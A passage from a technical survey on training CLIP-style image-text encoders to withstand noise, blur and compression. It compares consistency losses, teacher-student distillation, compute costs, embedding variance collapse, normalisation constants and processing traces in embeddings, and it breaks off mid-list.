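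In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a mild version of this method to train Meta's image-text model of the same name. They randomly changed the brightness and saturation of the images they matched to captions, partly to help with dark scenes, but added no noise, blur or compression.

### Contrasting two views of the same image

Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021), in *SLIP*, kept the caption loss and added SimCLR's loss between two views of the same image. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the unit-length vectors for the two views, and $\tau'$ a separate temperature. For the first view, the loss is

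$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{a_i^\top b_i/\tau'}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_i^\top b_j/\tau'} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{a_i^\top a_j/\tau'}}$$

The full loss averages this expression with the same one for the second view. Minimizing the loss pulls $a_i$ towards $b_i$ and pushes it away from both views of every other image. SLIP used batches of 4,096 images, so each view had one correct match and 8,190 wrong ones. Mu and colleagues gave the image loss the same weight as the caption loss.

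To use this loss for corruption training, a developer would keep one view clean and degrade the other. SLIP instead alters both views, much as SimCLR does, and matches a third copy, which is only cropped, to the caption. The alterations include blur, so SLIP is closer to corruption augmentation than most image-text methods. But it has no clean reference image and adds no noise, compression or weather effects.

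The image loss has weaknesses for this purpose. Its gradient moves the embeddings of both views, so the clean embedding would drift towards the degraded one. It also treats every other image in the batch as a wrong match, so it pushes apart different photographs of the same kind of object.

The third weakness is that SLIP uses two projection heads. The image loss is computed on the 256-dimensional output of one head, while zero-shot classification uses the 512-dimensional output of the other, so two views can match closely at the first head and still differ at the second.

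The image loss doesn't need captioned images. SLIP did equally well when Mu and colleagues computed the image loss on 15 million images that they didn't use for the caption loss. Developers could therefore corrupt only images without captions, which would avoid conflicts between altered images and their text.

### Penalising the distance between embeddings

A more direct loss measures how far the degraded embedding lies from the clean one:

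$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cos}} = 1 - \tilde u_i^\top\, \text{sg}(u_i), \qquad \left\lVert \tilde u_i - \text{sg}(u_i)\right\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cos}}$$

The second equation holds because both vectors have length one, so cosine distance and squared distance differ only by a factor of two. Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means the program uses the value of $u_i$ but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives.

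The caption similarities in the example don't determine how similar the two images are. If the image similarity is 0.90, the cosine loss is 0.10 and the squared distance is 0.20. But if the three caption vectors are at right angles, the example's caption probabilities are also possible with an image similarity of about 0.999, which gives a cosine loss of only 0.001. The cosine loss treats all directions alike, so it can penalize a large move that leaves the predicted caption unchanged more than a tiny move that changes it.

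The gradient of the cosine loss is also small. Its size is the sine of the angle between the two embeddings, or 0.44 at a similarity of 0.90. If the caption embeddings are at right angles to each other, the caption loss has a gradient of about 38 on the same embedding, because its gradient is divided by the temperature. With equal weights, the caption loss would therefore dominate on this image. The cosine loss matters more on images where the correct caption already scores well above the others, because it still has a gradient there after the caption loss's gradient has become small.

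#### Why distance alone permits collapse

An encoder can reduce the distance loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding, a failure researchers call collapse. Each degraded copy then matches its clean original exactly, but the encoder can no longer distinguish a dog from a bridge.

The caption loss discourages collapse. With constant image embeddings and a batch of 32,768 pairs, the caption loss is at least $\ln 32{,}768 \approx 10.4$, which the model reaches by giving every caption the same probability. The cosine loss never exceeds 2, so collapse can reduce it by at most 2, far less than it raises the caption loss, unless the developer gives the cosine loss a very large weight. SLIP's image loss also discourages collapse, because its wrong matches penalise identical embeddings.

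A milder failure is still possible. Bao and colleagues found that corruption crowds the embeddings of different images together. If the clean embeddings can also move, the encoder can lower the distance loss by pulling them into the same crowded region.

#### What stopping the gradient does

Without the stop, the loss also has a gradient with respect to the clean embedding:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\left(1 - \tilde u_i^\top u_i\right) = -\tilde u_i$$

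When gradients flow through both embeddings, the loss pulls the clean embedding towards the degraded one as strongly as it pulls the degraded one towards the clean one. At a cosine similarity of 0.90, the two are about 26 degrees apart, so if nothing else acted on them, each would move about 13 degrees before they met. The clean embedding would then lose detail that only the clean image shows. Stopping the gradient at the clean embedding sets the loss's derivative with respect to that embedding to zero, so the loss moves only the degraded one.

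Stopping the gradient through the clean embedding only partly protects it, because the same encoder produces both embeddings. A weight update that moves the degraded embedding can also shift the clean one, and the caption loss on clean images has to counteract that shift. Stopping the gradient also doesn't rule out collapse, since the distance is still zero if the encoder gives every image the same embedding.

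Perception Encoder includes a cosine term in its loss, but applies it to masked images rather than corrupted ones. Bolya and colleagues copy 8,192 of the 131,072 images in each batch and mask some patches in each copy. They then maximise the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the masked patches and for the same patches in the full image. They exclude the copies from the caption loss because matching masked images to captions might change how the encoder treats whole ones. Matching corrupted copies to captions could similarly change how it treats clean images.

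### Matching the probabilities over captions

Another option is to compare the two rows of caption probabilities instead of the embeddings. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_j \text{sg}(p_{ij})\log\frac{\text{sg}(p_{ij})}{\tilde p_{ij}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}}{\partial \tilde u_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j\left(\tilde p_{ij} - p_{ij}\right)v_j$$

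The gradient is the same as for the caption loss, except that the target is the clean image's probabilities instead of the single correct caption. In the example, the KL loss is 0.281, and it pulls towards the first caption with a strength of 26.4, compared with 27.0 for the caption loss. The two gradients are close because more than 99% of the clean image's probability is on its own caption.

The caption loss and the KL loss differ when the clean image is ambiguous. Suppose it fits its own caption, "a dog on the beach", and another image's caption, "our dog by the sea", equally well. The caption loss pushes the degraded copy away from the second caption, while the KL loss trains the model to match the copy to both equally. But the KL loss also trains the model to repeat its mistakes on the degraded copy when it matches the clean image to a wrong caption.

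The KL loss is also barely affected by changes to the embedding that keep the leading captions' probabilities the same. For example, adding the same amount to every similarity changes none of the probabilities.

Image-text training has used this kind of loss for a different purpose. *Data-Efficient Language-Supervised Zero-Shot Learning with Self-Distillation* (2021) describes a KL loss between the model's probabilities over the batch and those of a copy whose weights are a slow-moving average of the model's. The loss is meant to reduce the effect of captions that describe their images poorly or also fit other images in the batch.

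#### AugMix's Jensen-Shannon term

The KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on the order of the two distributions. Reversing them in the example raises it from 0.281 to 0.773. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to three versions of an image, one clean and two altered by AugMix:

$$M = \frac{p + \tilde p^{(1)} + \tilde p^{(2)}}{3}, \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[\tilde p^{(1)}\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[\tilde p^{(2)}\,\|\,M]\right)$$

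The gradient pulls all three distributions, including the clean image's, towards their average. Only the clean image also has a loss for its correct label, which helps keep its prediction accurate. With three distributions, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so one badly damaged image can't produce a very large loss. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the two-image version, which gives 0.090 in the example, worked less well.

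Most of AugMix's benefit comes from its augmented images rather than its Jensen-Shannon loss. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, one classifier had an error rate of 26.9% with standard training, 13.1% with AugMix images alone, and 11.2% with the loss added.

The type of encoder may matter too. Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, added the same term to several kinds of augmentation. It raised a small Vision Transformer's accuracy on corrupted images by close to 5 points in many cases, while results for a ResNet-50 were mixed. That is encouraging for CLIP, whose most widely used encoders are Vision Transformers. But both studies compared probabilities over fixed class labels. In image-text training, captions would replace the classes and change with every batch.

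#### A test with real clean and degraded pairs

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, tried a cosine loss and a KL loss on pairs of clean images and copies degraded by JPEG compression, blur or downsampling. Their KL loss adds the divergences in both directions. They stop the gradient on the clean side because, they argue, the model could otherwise minimize the loss by becoming equally uncertain about both images.

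Their model is a detector of AI-generated images and has no text encoder. The table shows its average accuracy at three levels of JPEG compression:

| Training | Accuracy on compressed images |
|---|---|
| Baseline without pairs | 54.1% |
| Pairs with cosine loss | 70.7% |
| Pairs with KL loss | 72.9% |
| Pairs with both | 71.1% |

Yang and colleagues describe freezing the image encoder and training only a small classifier on top of it. The cosine loss compares the frozen encoder's outputs, so training the classifier can't change it. In this set-up, the loss can't have contributed to the 16.6-point improvement that seems to come from it. The improvement probably came from training the classifier on labelled degraded images, which all three paired versions did.

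By the same reasoning, the last two rows differ only by chance, which suggests that random variation accounts for about 2 points. The KL loss then adds between 0.4 and 2.2 points. The experiment can't show whether a cosine loss would help a trainable encoder.

### Learning from a teacher that receives the clean image

The remaining approach uses two encoders. A teacher with weights $\phi$ processes the clean image $x$, and a student with weights $\theta$ learns to reproduce the teacher's output from the degraded copy $\tilde x$:

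$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teach}} = \left\lVert f_\theta(\tilde x) - f_\phi(x)\right\rVert^2$$

The gradient changes only the student. With unit-length embeddings and an image-to-image similarity of 0.90, the loss is again 0.20.

#### Frozen teachers

If the teacher's weights never change, its clean embeddings can't drift towards the degraded ones. The student also can no longer reach a low loss by collapsing to a constant output. The best constant is the average of the teacher's embeddings, which gives a loss equal to their variance, and that variance is well above zero for any useful teacher.

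Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, used this method with genuine corruption. Teacher and student started as identical copies of an image-only encoder. The student received images with 75% or 90% of their pixels blanked out, strong blur, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5, the latter stronger than any in ImageNet-C. The student had to match the teacher in three ways:

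- the vector that summarises the whole image, by squared distance
- the vectors for individual patches, also by squared distance
- the attention map, which shows how strongly the summary draws on each patch, by KL divergence

The patch and attention terms give the student more guidance than a single embedding would. But Alexis and colleagues trained a separate student for each distortion, so a user would have to know which distortion to expect.

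In an earlier method, Ravula and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder as the teacher. As Alexis and colleagues describe it, a contrastive loss pulled the student's embedding of a corrupted image towards the teacher's embedding of the clean one and pushed apart the embeddings of different images. This is close to corruption augmentation for CLIP, but it repairs an already trained encoder rather than changing the original pretraining.

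A frozen teacher has to exist before training starts, and the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher confuses two dog breeds in clean photographs, the loss trains the student to confuse them too.

#### Slowly averaged teachers

Developers who train from scratch have no finished teacher, so they build one from the student during training. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

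$$\phi \leftarrow \lambda\phi + (1-\lambda)\theta$$

In self-distillation, the teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. *SILC* (Naeem, Xian and colleagues, 2023) combines this method with the caption loss and sets the averaging coefficient $\lambda$ to 0.966, so the influence of any one step on the teacher halves about every 20 steps.

SILC's teacher receives large crops that cover 40 to 100% of the image. The student learns to match its output from small crops that cover 5 to 40%. A projection head turns each encoder's output into 65,536 numbers, $h^t$ for the teacher and $h^s$ for the student, and the loss compares them as probabilities:

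$$P^t = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h^t - c}{0.04}\right), \qquad P^s = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h^s}{0.1}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\sum_k P^t_k \log P^s_k$$

An averaged teacher can collapse along with its student, so SILC centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs. Centring subtracts a running average $c$ of those outputs, so the same few numbers can't dominate for every image. Centring alone could still let all the probabilities become equal. Sharpening counters this by giving the teacher a lower temperature than the student, which makes the teacher's probabilities more peaked.

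Naeem and colleagues also had to match every large crop to the caption, because otherwise a gap grew between the two losses. They kept $\lambda$ fixed instead of raising it towards 1 as earlier methods did, since a teacher that barely changes stops learning from the captions. Both choices would probably matter for corruption training too.

Most of SILC's improvement on clean images came from matching additional views to the captions, not from the self-distillation loss. In a shorter training run by Naeem and colleagues, the additional views raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.7% to 73.6%. Adding weight averaging raised it to 73.7%, and then adding the self-distillation loss raised it to 74.3%.

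*TIPS* (2024) combines the same kind of crop matching with a masking loss. The student receives an image with hidden patches and predicts the teacher's output for each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_n m_n \sum_k P^t_{n,k}\log P^s_{n,k}$$

$m_n$ is 1 if patch $n$ is hidden and 0 if it is visible. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed $m_n$, so the loss also covers visible patches. Under the old loss, the outputs for visible patches could be almost anything as long as they helped predict the hidden ones. Noise and blur usually affect every patch, so a version of this loss for corrupted images should probably cover every patch too.

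Cao and colleagues also simplified the teacher. They argue that the caption loss already keeps the encoder from collapsing, so the encoder doesn't need an averaged copy. But the caption loss doesn't act on the projection head, which could still give the same output for every image. So they averaged only the head and used the same encoder for teacher and student. This kept most of the performance and cut the number of parameters in training by 42% for a base-sized model. When they stopped averaging the head too, training became severely unstable.

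Mohan, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *GoldiCLIP*, apply self-distillation to two image vectors. One is the usual summary of the whole image, and the other gives more weight to patches that are relevant to a particular caption. For each large crop $g$ and small crop $l$, the loss adds the cross-entropy $H$ for both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = \sum_{g}\sum_{l}\left[H\!\left(P^{t,g}, P^{s,l}\right) + H\!\left(P^{t,g}_{\text{text}}, P^{s,l}_{\text{text}}\right)\right]$$

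A small crop may contain nothing that the caption mentions, which makes the caption-dependent vector noisy and could destabilise training or cause collapse. Mohan and colleagues therefore average the vector over all the captions in the batch before comparing teacher and student. A heavily corrupted image could cause the same problem.

SILC, TIPS and GoldiCLIP train on crops, and TIPS adds masks. *MaskCLIP* (2022) also uses masks, and its teacher receives the full image. Crops and masks hide part of an image but leave the remaining pixels intact. Noise and blur damage the pixels without changing the composition, so success with crops is weak evidence that the same loss would help with corruption.

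*Multilingual Vision-Language Pre-training for the Remote Sensing Domain* (2024) applies distortions as well as crops, but it distorts the teacher's images as well as the student's, so the student has no clean target. A version adapted to corruption augmentation would give the teacher a clean crop and the student a degraded copy of the same crop.

### What the extra images cost

The main drawback of these losses is the extra compute needed to run more images through the encoder. If training uses only the caption loss and replaces some clean images with degraded ones, it needs no extra passes. A distance or KL loss adds one pass for each degraded copy, since the clean embedding is already computed for the caption loss. AugMix's Jensen-Shannon term adds two per image.

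Using a separate teacher alongside the caption loss also requires two passes per image, one by the student on the degraded version and one by the teacher on the clean version. The teacher's pass needs no gradients, which take roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass, so it uses about a third of the compute of a full training pass.

Published image-text models need these extra passes for each training image:

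| Model | Altered images in the extra loss | Extra student passes | Extra teacher passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | Two views with crops, flips, colour changes and blur | 2 full-size | None |
| Perception Encoder | Masked copies of 1 in 16 images | 0.06 full-size | None |
| SILC | Eight small crops | 1 full-size, 8 small | 2 |
| TIPSv2 | Six small crops and a masked copy | 1 full-size, 6 small | None, if it reuses the student's pass |
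| GoldiCLIP | Six small crops | 6 small | 1 |

With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each of SILC's small crops has 36 patches and a full-size view has 256, so all eight small crops together take little more compute than one full-size view.

SLIP runs three times as many images through the encoder as CLIP, but training took only 37% longer when Mu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on 64 GPUs (30.5 hours, compared with 22.3 for CLIP). This may be partly because loading data and running the text encoder take about the same time in both cases.

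Memory can be the tighter limit, since SLIP stores about three times as many intermediate results. When Umakantha and colleagues added the Jensen-Shannon term to the training of their small Vision Transformer, they cut the batch from 400 images to 150 and used four processors instead of two. A smaller batch is a bigger problem for CLIP than for a classifier because each image is compared with fewer wrong captions, which makes the caption loss easier to minimize.

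Developers can limit the extra computation by applying the loss to only some images, as Perception Encoder does. If 5% of images had a degraded copy and a distance loss, the image encoder would process only 5% more images. None of these losses slows the finished model, which still processes each image once.

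## What corruption does to the embeddings, and what augmentation changes

Corruption causes zero-shot errors by moving the image's embedding. Bao and colleagues measured this in three CLIP models and found that the embeddings of corrupted images move closer together, whether or not the images show the same kind of object. Corruption augmentation should help if it prevents this, but the evidence that it does is indirect and comes mainly from an experiment on much milder image changes.

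### How the embeddings crowd together

Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $\bar u_c$ the average embedding of class $c$, and $\bar u$ the average over all images. For $N$ images in $C$ classes of equal size, Bao and colleagues split the spread of the embeddings into two parts:

$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\lVert \bar u_c - \bar u\rVert^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert u_i - \bar u_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

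Here $c(i)$ is the class of image $i$. Classification is easiest when the classes lie far apart (high between-class variance) and the images of each class lie close together (low within-class variance).

The two parts add up to the total variance. Because every embedding has length one, the total also equals $1 - \lVert\bar u\rVert^2$, and $\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images. If that average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total variance falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

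For all 15 corruption types, both parts shrank as severity rose. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. They then correlated each part with accuracy across the clean images and the 75 corrupted versions:

| Model | Test set | Correlation of accuracy with between-class variance | Correlation of accuracy with within-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.83 |
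| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-C | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.78 |

(CIFAR-10-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100-C is its counterpart with 100 classes.)

Higher severity lowers both between-class variance and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Their very close correlation therefore doesn't prove that the fall in variance causes the errors. Within-class variance, for example, also falls along with accuracy, even though lower within-class variance should make classification easier.

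### How corruption dilutes the class signal

To explain the collapse, Bao and colleagues analyse a simplified encoder with two classes. Before the final scaling to length one, each image has four groups of features:

- Class features, equal to $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other.
- Background features, $d_b$ values that are randomly 1 or −1 and have nothing to do with the class.
- A shared corruption signal $s\delta$, which is the same for every image and grows with severity $s$.
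- Random corruption noise, $d_n$ values that are randomly $s$ or $-s$.

The squared length of this vector is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_b + s^2(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_n)$. The encoder divides by the length, so with many images the variances approach

$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_b + s^2(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_n)}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{d_b + s^2 d_n}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_b + s^2(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_n)}$$

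The class signal $\mu$ takes up a smaller share of the embedding because the corruption signal takes up more of it, not because $\mu$ shrinks before scaling.

The table shows an invented example with $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 4$, $d_b = 12$, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 3$ and $d_n = 1$:

| Severity $s$ | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Share of the common signal | Similarity of an image to its clean original |
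|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.71 |

Between-class variance always falls as severity rises. Within-class variance falls only if $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is larger than $d_n/d_b$, so the shared signal must be strong enough to outweigh the random noise. Since both variances fell in the measurements, Bao and colleagues infer that common corruptions add a large shared signal to the embeddings.

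Dilution alone doesn't change any prediction in this model. The predicted class depends on the sign of $u^\top(w_1 - w_0)$, where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the class vectors, and dividing $u$ by a larger length doesn't change the sign. An error occurs only if the corruption features overlap with $w_1 - w_0$. The shared signal then pushes every image towards the same class, while the random noise pushes different images in different directions. Both effects grow with severity, while the class signal stays the same size. Between-class variance is therefore better seen as a measure of how much corruption signal the embedding contains than as the direct cause of the errors.

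In the model, the squared similarity to the clean embedding (the last column of the table) equals the fraction of between-class variance that remains after corruption. For example, 0.89² is about 0.8, and 0.20 is 80% of 0.25. A distance loss that pulls a degraded embedding towards the clean one would therefore also counter variance collapse by restoring between-class variance. This is less certain in a real encoder, because corruption can also damage the class features themselves.

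#### A test that reverses the collapse

Bao and colleagues tried to undo the collapse in an already trained model with Mint, a method that adapts CLIP to unlabelled test images as they arrive. Mint treats the model's predictions as labels and adjusts the encoder to increase the variance between the predicted classes. It changes only the parameters of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale individual features. For the simplified encoder, they prove that one such step reduces the weight on the shared corruption signal. The step also raises the weight on the class features, provided the predictions depend more on them than on the background or noise.

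On ImageNet-C at severity 5, ViT-L/14 scored 39.6% with a single prompt, 41.6% with an ensemble of prompts, and 47.0% with Mint, which also uses an ensemble. Between-class variance, measured with the true labels, rose along with accuracy. The encoder therefore retains some information about the objects even under the heaviest corruption, and rescaling features can recover part of it.

Not all of this gain comes from removing corruption. Mint also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 73.0% to 75.6%. It moves the class vectors towards the average embeddings of the test images, which could help on any test set.

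### Why naming the corruption doesn't help

Adachi and colleagues found the same crowding with a different measure, the uniformity loss, which is the average of $e^{-\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2}$ over pairs of images. It equals 1 if all embeddings are identical. They also measured entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more classes. These are their results for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION:

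| Test images | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.97% | 0.513 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 74.36% | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 32.91% | 0.538 | 1.220 |
| ImageNet-C, defocus blur | 28.18% | 0.682 | 2.011 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 6.02% | 0.855 | 3.773 |
| ImageNet-C, mean of 15 types | 23.06% | 0.715 | 2.395 |

The uniformity losses correspond to a cosine similarity between images of about 0.67 on clean images, 0.83 on the average corruption and 0.92 under Gaussian noise, assuming all pairs of images are equally similar.

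The most informative comparison is with ImageNet-A, whose photographs are undamaged but were chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy on them is nearly as low as under defocus blur, yet their embeddings are hardly more crowded than those of ordinary photographs. Crowding is therefore not just a by-product of low accuracy.

Adachi and colleagues argue that corruption destroys information that no encoder can restore, and they expect embeddings to become less varied as a result. An embedding can't contain more information about the original image than the corrupted pixels do, but this is only an upper limit, and Mint's gains show that CLIP doesn't use all the information that remains. Random noise can also make embeddings more varied.

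Prompts can't make up for the crowding. In the baseline scores, prompts that name the corruption gave slightly lower accuracy than plain ones. Adachi and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly by generating ten synonyms for each corruption's name with GPT-4o, a language model, and averaging the resulting prompts. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points on every corruption type.

When Adachi and colleagues asked CLIP to choose among the 15 corruption names instead of object classes, it was right 23.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Accuracy varied widely by type, and the model correctly named the corruption in 79% of foggy images, 76% of those with motion blur and 69% of those with defocus blur. Naming the corruption in the prompt still lowered object accuracy on all three, so a failure to recognise the corruption may not fully explain the drop.

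A more likely reason is that the same words go into every prompt. If adding "corrupted by fog" moves all class vectors in roughly the same direction, it adds roughly the same amount to the image's similarity with every class, and the class ranking stays the same. Describing the fog in the prompt can't separate image embeddings that the fog has pushed together.

### Input normalisation

Part of CLIP's weakness to noise may come from how it normalises images. CLIP divides the colour channels by 0.26 to 0.28, whereas many supervised Vision Transformers divide by 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore reaches CLIP's first layer with a standard deviation of up to 0.38, compared with 0.20 in those supervised models. Kim, Kawano and colleagues argue in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) that this difference explains much of CLIP's vulnerability to Gaussian noise.

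The study first ranked 1,174 pretrained vision models by ImageNet accuracy with and without noise. CLIP encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet dropped in the ranking under noise, while supervised encoders of the same size rose. The gap is less clear in the accuracy figures themselves. Among eight versions of ViT-B/16, the four CLIP encoders lost 15 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and the four supervised ones lost 11 to 21.

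The stronger evidence comes from changing the constants. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on clean photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, using one of three sets of constants, and then added Gaussian noise to the test images. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.22, which is milder than severity 4 in ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy on noisy images, averaged over five runs:

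| Encoder before fine-tuning | Divided by 0.5 | Divided by about 0.27 (CLIP's constants) | Divided by about 0.23 (ImageNet's constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 77.3% | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 75.6% | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| Supervised, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 89.2% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Supervised, larger ImageNet-21k | 92.6% | 91.9% | 92.0% |

Dividing by 0.5 raised accuracy under noise by 7.1 points for OpenAI's model and by 21.6 points for the LAION-2B model. The 7.1-point gain is uncertain because results with the new constants had a standard deviation of 5.1 points between runs. But OpenAI's model also improved by 7 to 17 points on the other four datasets that Kim and colleagues tested.

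To look for other causes, Kim and colleagues replaced one block of OpenAI's encoder at a time with the matching block of a supervised encoder. With ImageNet's constants, this gave between 18.8% and 60.8% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 58.4% for the unmodified encoder. Replacing a single weight matrix in the last block gave 63.8%. These swaps are a crude test, because blocks from two separately trained networks may not work well together. CLIP also has an extra normalisation layer before its first block, but networks trained with this layer did better under noise than networks without it.

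The theoretical explanation is weaker than the measurements. Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far a pixel perturbation can move the encoder's output, and the bound is 1.91 times as large with CLIP's normalisation constants as with 0.5. But normalisation scales the image and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. A network could cancel the effect entirely by using smaller weights in its first layer. The supervised encoders also lost only about a point with CLIP's constants, although the bound grows by the same factor for them. The benefit probably depends on how CLIP's pretrained weights respond to rescaled inputs.

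Some of the gain may also reflect better fine-tuning in general. On photographs of aircraft, dividing by 0.5 raised the accuracy of OpenAI's model from 49.1% to 66.0% with noise and from 61.9% to 73.4% without it.

Still, changing the constants takes almost no effort and requires no corrupted images, so developers who fine-tune CLIP have good reason to try it. It isn't a fix for zero-shot classification with a finished model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder after changing its constants, and without that step, dividing by 0.5 would leave CLIP with images that have about half the contrast it was trained on. They tested only Gaussian noise. Even with the new constants, the two CLIP encoders in the table remained 12 to 17 points behind the supervised ones on noisy images of pets. OpenAI's encoder came much closer, at 87.2%, when Kim and colleagues started from a version already fine-tuned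 on ImageNet.

### Traces of compression and cameras

Corruption signals can be present in the embedding even when a person can't see them in the image. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen encoders for such signals: 24 trained on images and text, 11 supervised classifiers and 12 image-only self-supervised models. They altered images from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in four ways:

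| Alteration | Settings | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour detail | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double | 33.3% |
| Interpolation during resizing | Four methods of computing new pixel values | 25% |

For each alteration, Ramos and colleagues gave every training image a random setting and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. A linear classifier just computes weighted sums of the embedding's values, so it can succeed only if information about the setting is easy to extract.

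Image-text models retained the most information about the alterations. On ImageNet, the best of them predicted compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. A model with a ConvNeXt encoder, a modern type of convolutional network, did best on all four alterations. Several supervised ConvNeXts also scored highly, so the type of encoder matters as well as the training method. Self-supervised models generally scored lowest. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best models' accuracy was still well above 25%.

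These results qualify Adachi and colleagues' conclusion from the naming test. Their CLIP model correctly named the corruption in only 1.3% of heavily compressed JPEGs, yet a linear classifier can distinguish much milder levels of compression using the embeddings of similar models. Image-text encoders can represent compression without placing it near the words that describe it, which makes sense if captions rarely mention it.

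The embeddings also contain information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, with the camera data stored in the files. A photograph's subject can reveal something about the camera (photographers often use a long lens for birds, for instance), so they masked the central 95% of each image, which left too little to recognise the subject. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. All the image-text models identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers. The differences between types of training were smaller here than for compression, and self-supervised models were best at identifying some camera settings.

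### When matching compression misleads a classifier

A trace in the embedding does no harm if it doesn't affect the comparison between classes. To find out whether it does, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training images most similar to a test image and predicts their most common class. It used ten neighbours on ImageNet and one on iNaturalist. They compared five arrangements of the training images:

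| Arrangement | Training images of the correct class | Training images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| All match | Same setting as the test image | Same setting |
| None match | Different setting | Different setting |
| Only the correct class matches | Same setting | Different setting |
| Only the wrong classes match | Different setting | Same setting |
| Random | Random setting | Random setting |

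Suppose a test image has a similarity of 0.80 to a training image of its own class and 0.78 to one of another class, and that matching compression adds 0.03. (These numbers are invented.) The classifier is right if both training images match the test image's compression (0.83 against 0.81) or if neither does (0.80 against 0.78). But if only the image of the wrong class matches, that image scores 0.81 against 0.80, and the classifier is wrong.

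Accuracy changed substantially when compression matched only the correct class or only the wrong ones. It was usually slightly below the baseline when no images matched or the settings were random. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference. Image-text models were the most sensitive and self-supervised models the least.

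The usual robustness test uses clean training images and altered test images. This resembles the second arrangement, so the test can miss this weakness. But the two arrangements that reveal it are extreme, because the compression setting distinguishes the correct class from all the others. Something similar could happen if most pictures of one class came from a website with its own compression settings. Zero-shot classification is less vulnerable because its class vectors are made from text, which has no image compression to match.

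A test with real cameras gave a similar result. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the matching one from the other type of camera. Some encoders were almost always right when the other pictures in the search came from the same type of camera as the match. When those pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, their success rate could fall below 85%. The gap was again largest for image-text models.

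### Retraining with stronger augmentation

Self-supervised models train on heavily altered images, which could explain why they retain fewer traces. They also differ from CLIP in their data and losses, so Ramos and colleagues tested the explanation by training two pairs of CLIP models, with the models in each pair differing only in augmentation. They used a ViT-B/32 and YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. One pair started from scratch and the other from a checkpoint trained on LAION-2B. In each pair, one model had OpenCLIP's usual mild augmentation, and the other also had random colour changes, greyscale and blur. All four trained for 32 passes over the data, in batches of about 32,000 image-caption pairs.

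The stronger augmentation had three effects:

- Linear classifiers became much worse at predicting compression, sharpening and the other processing settings.
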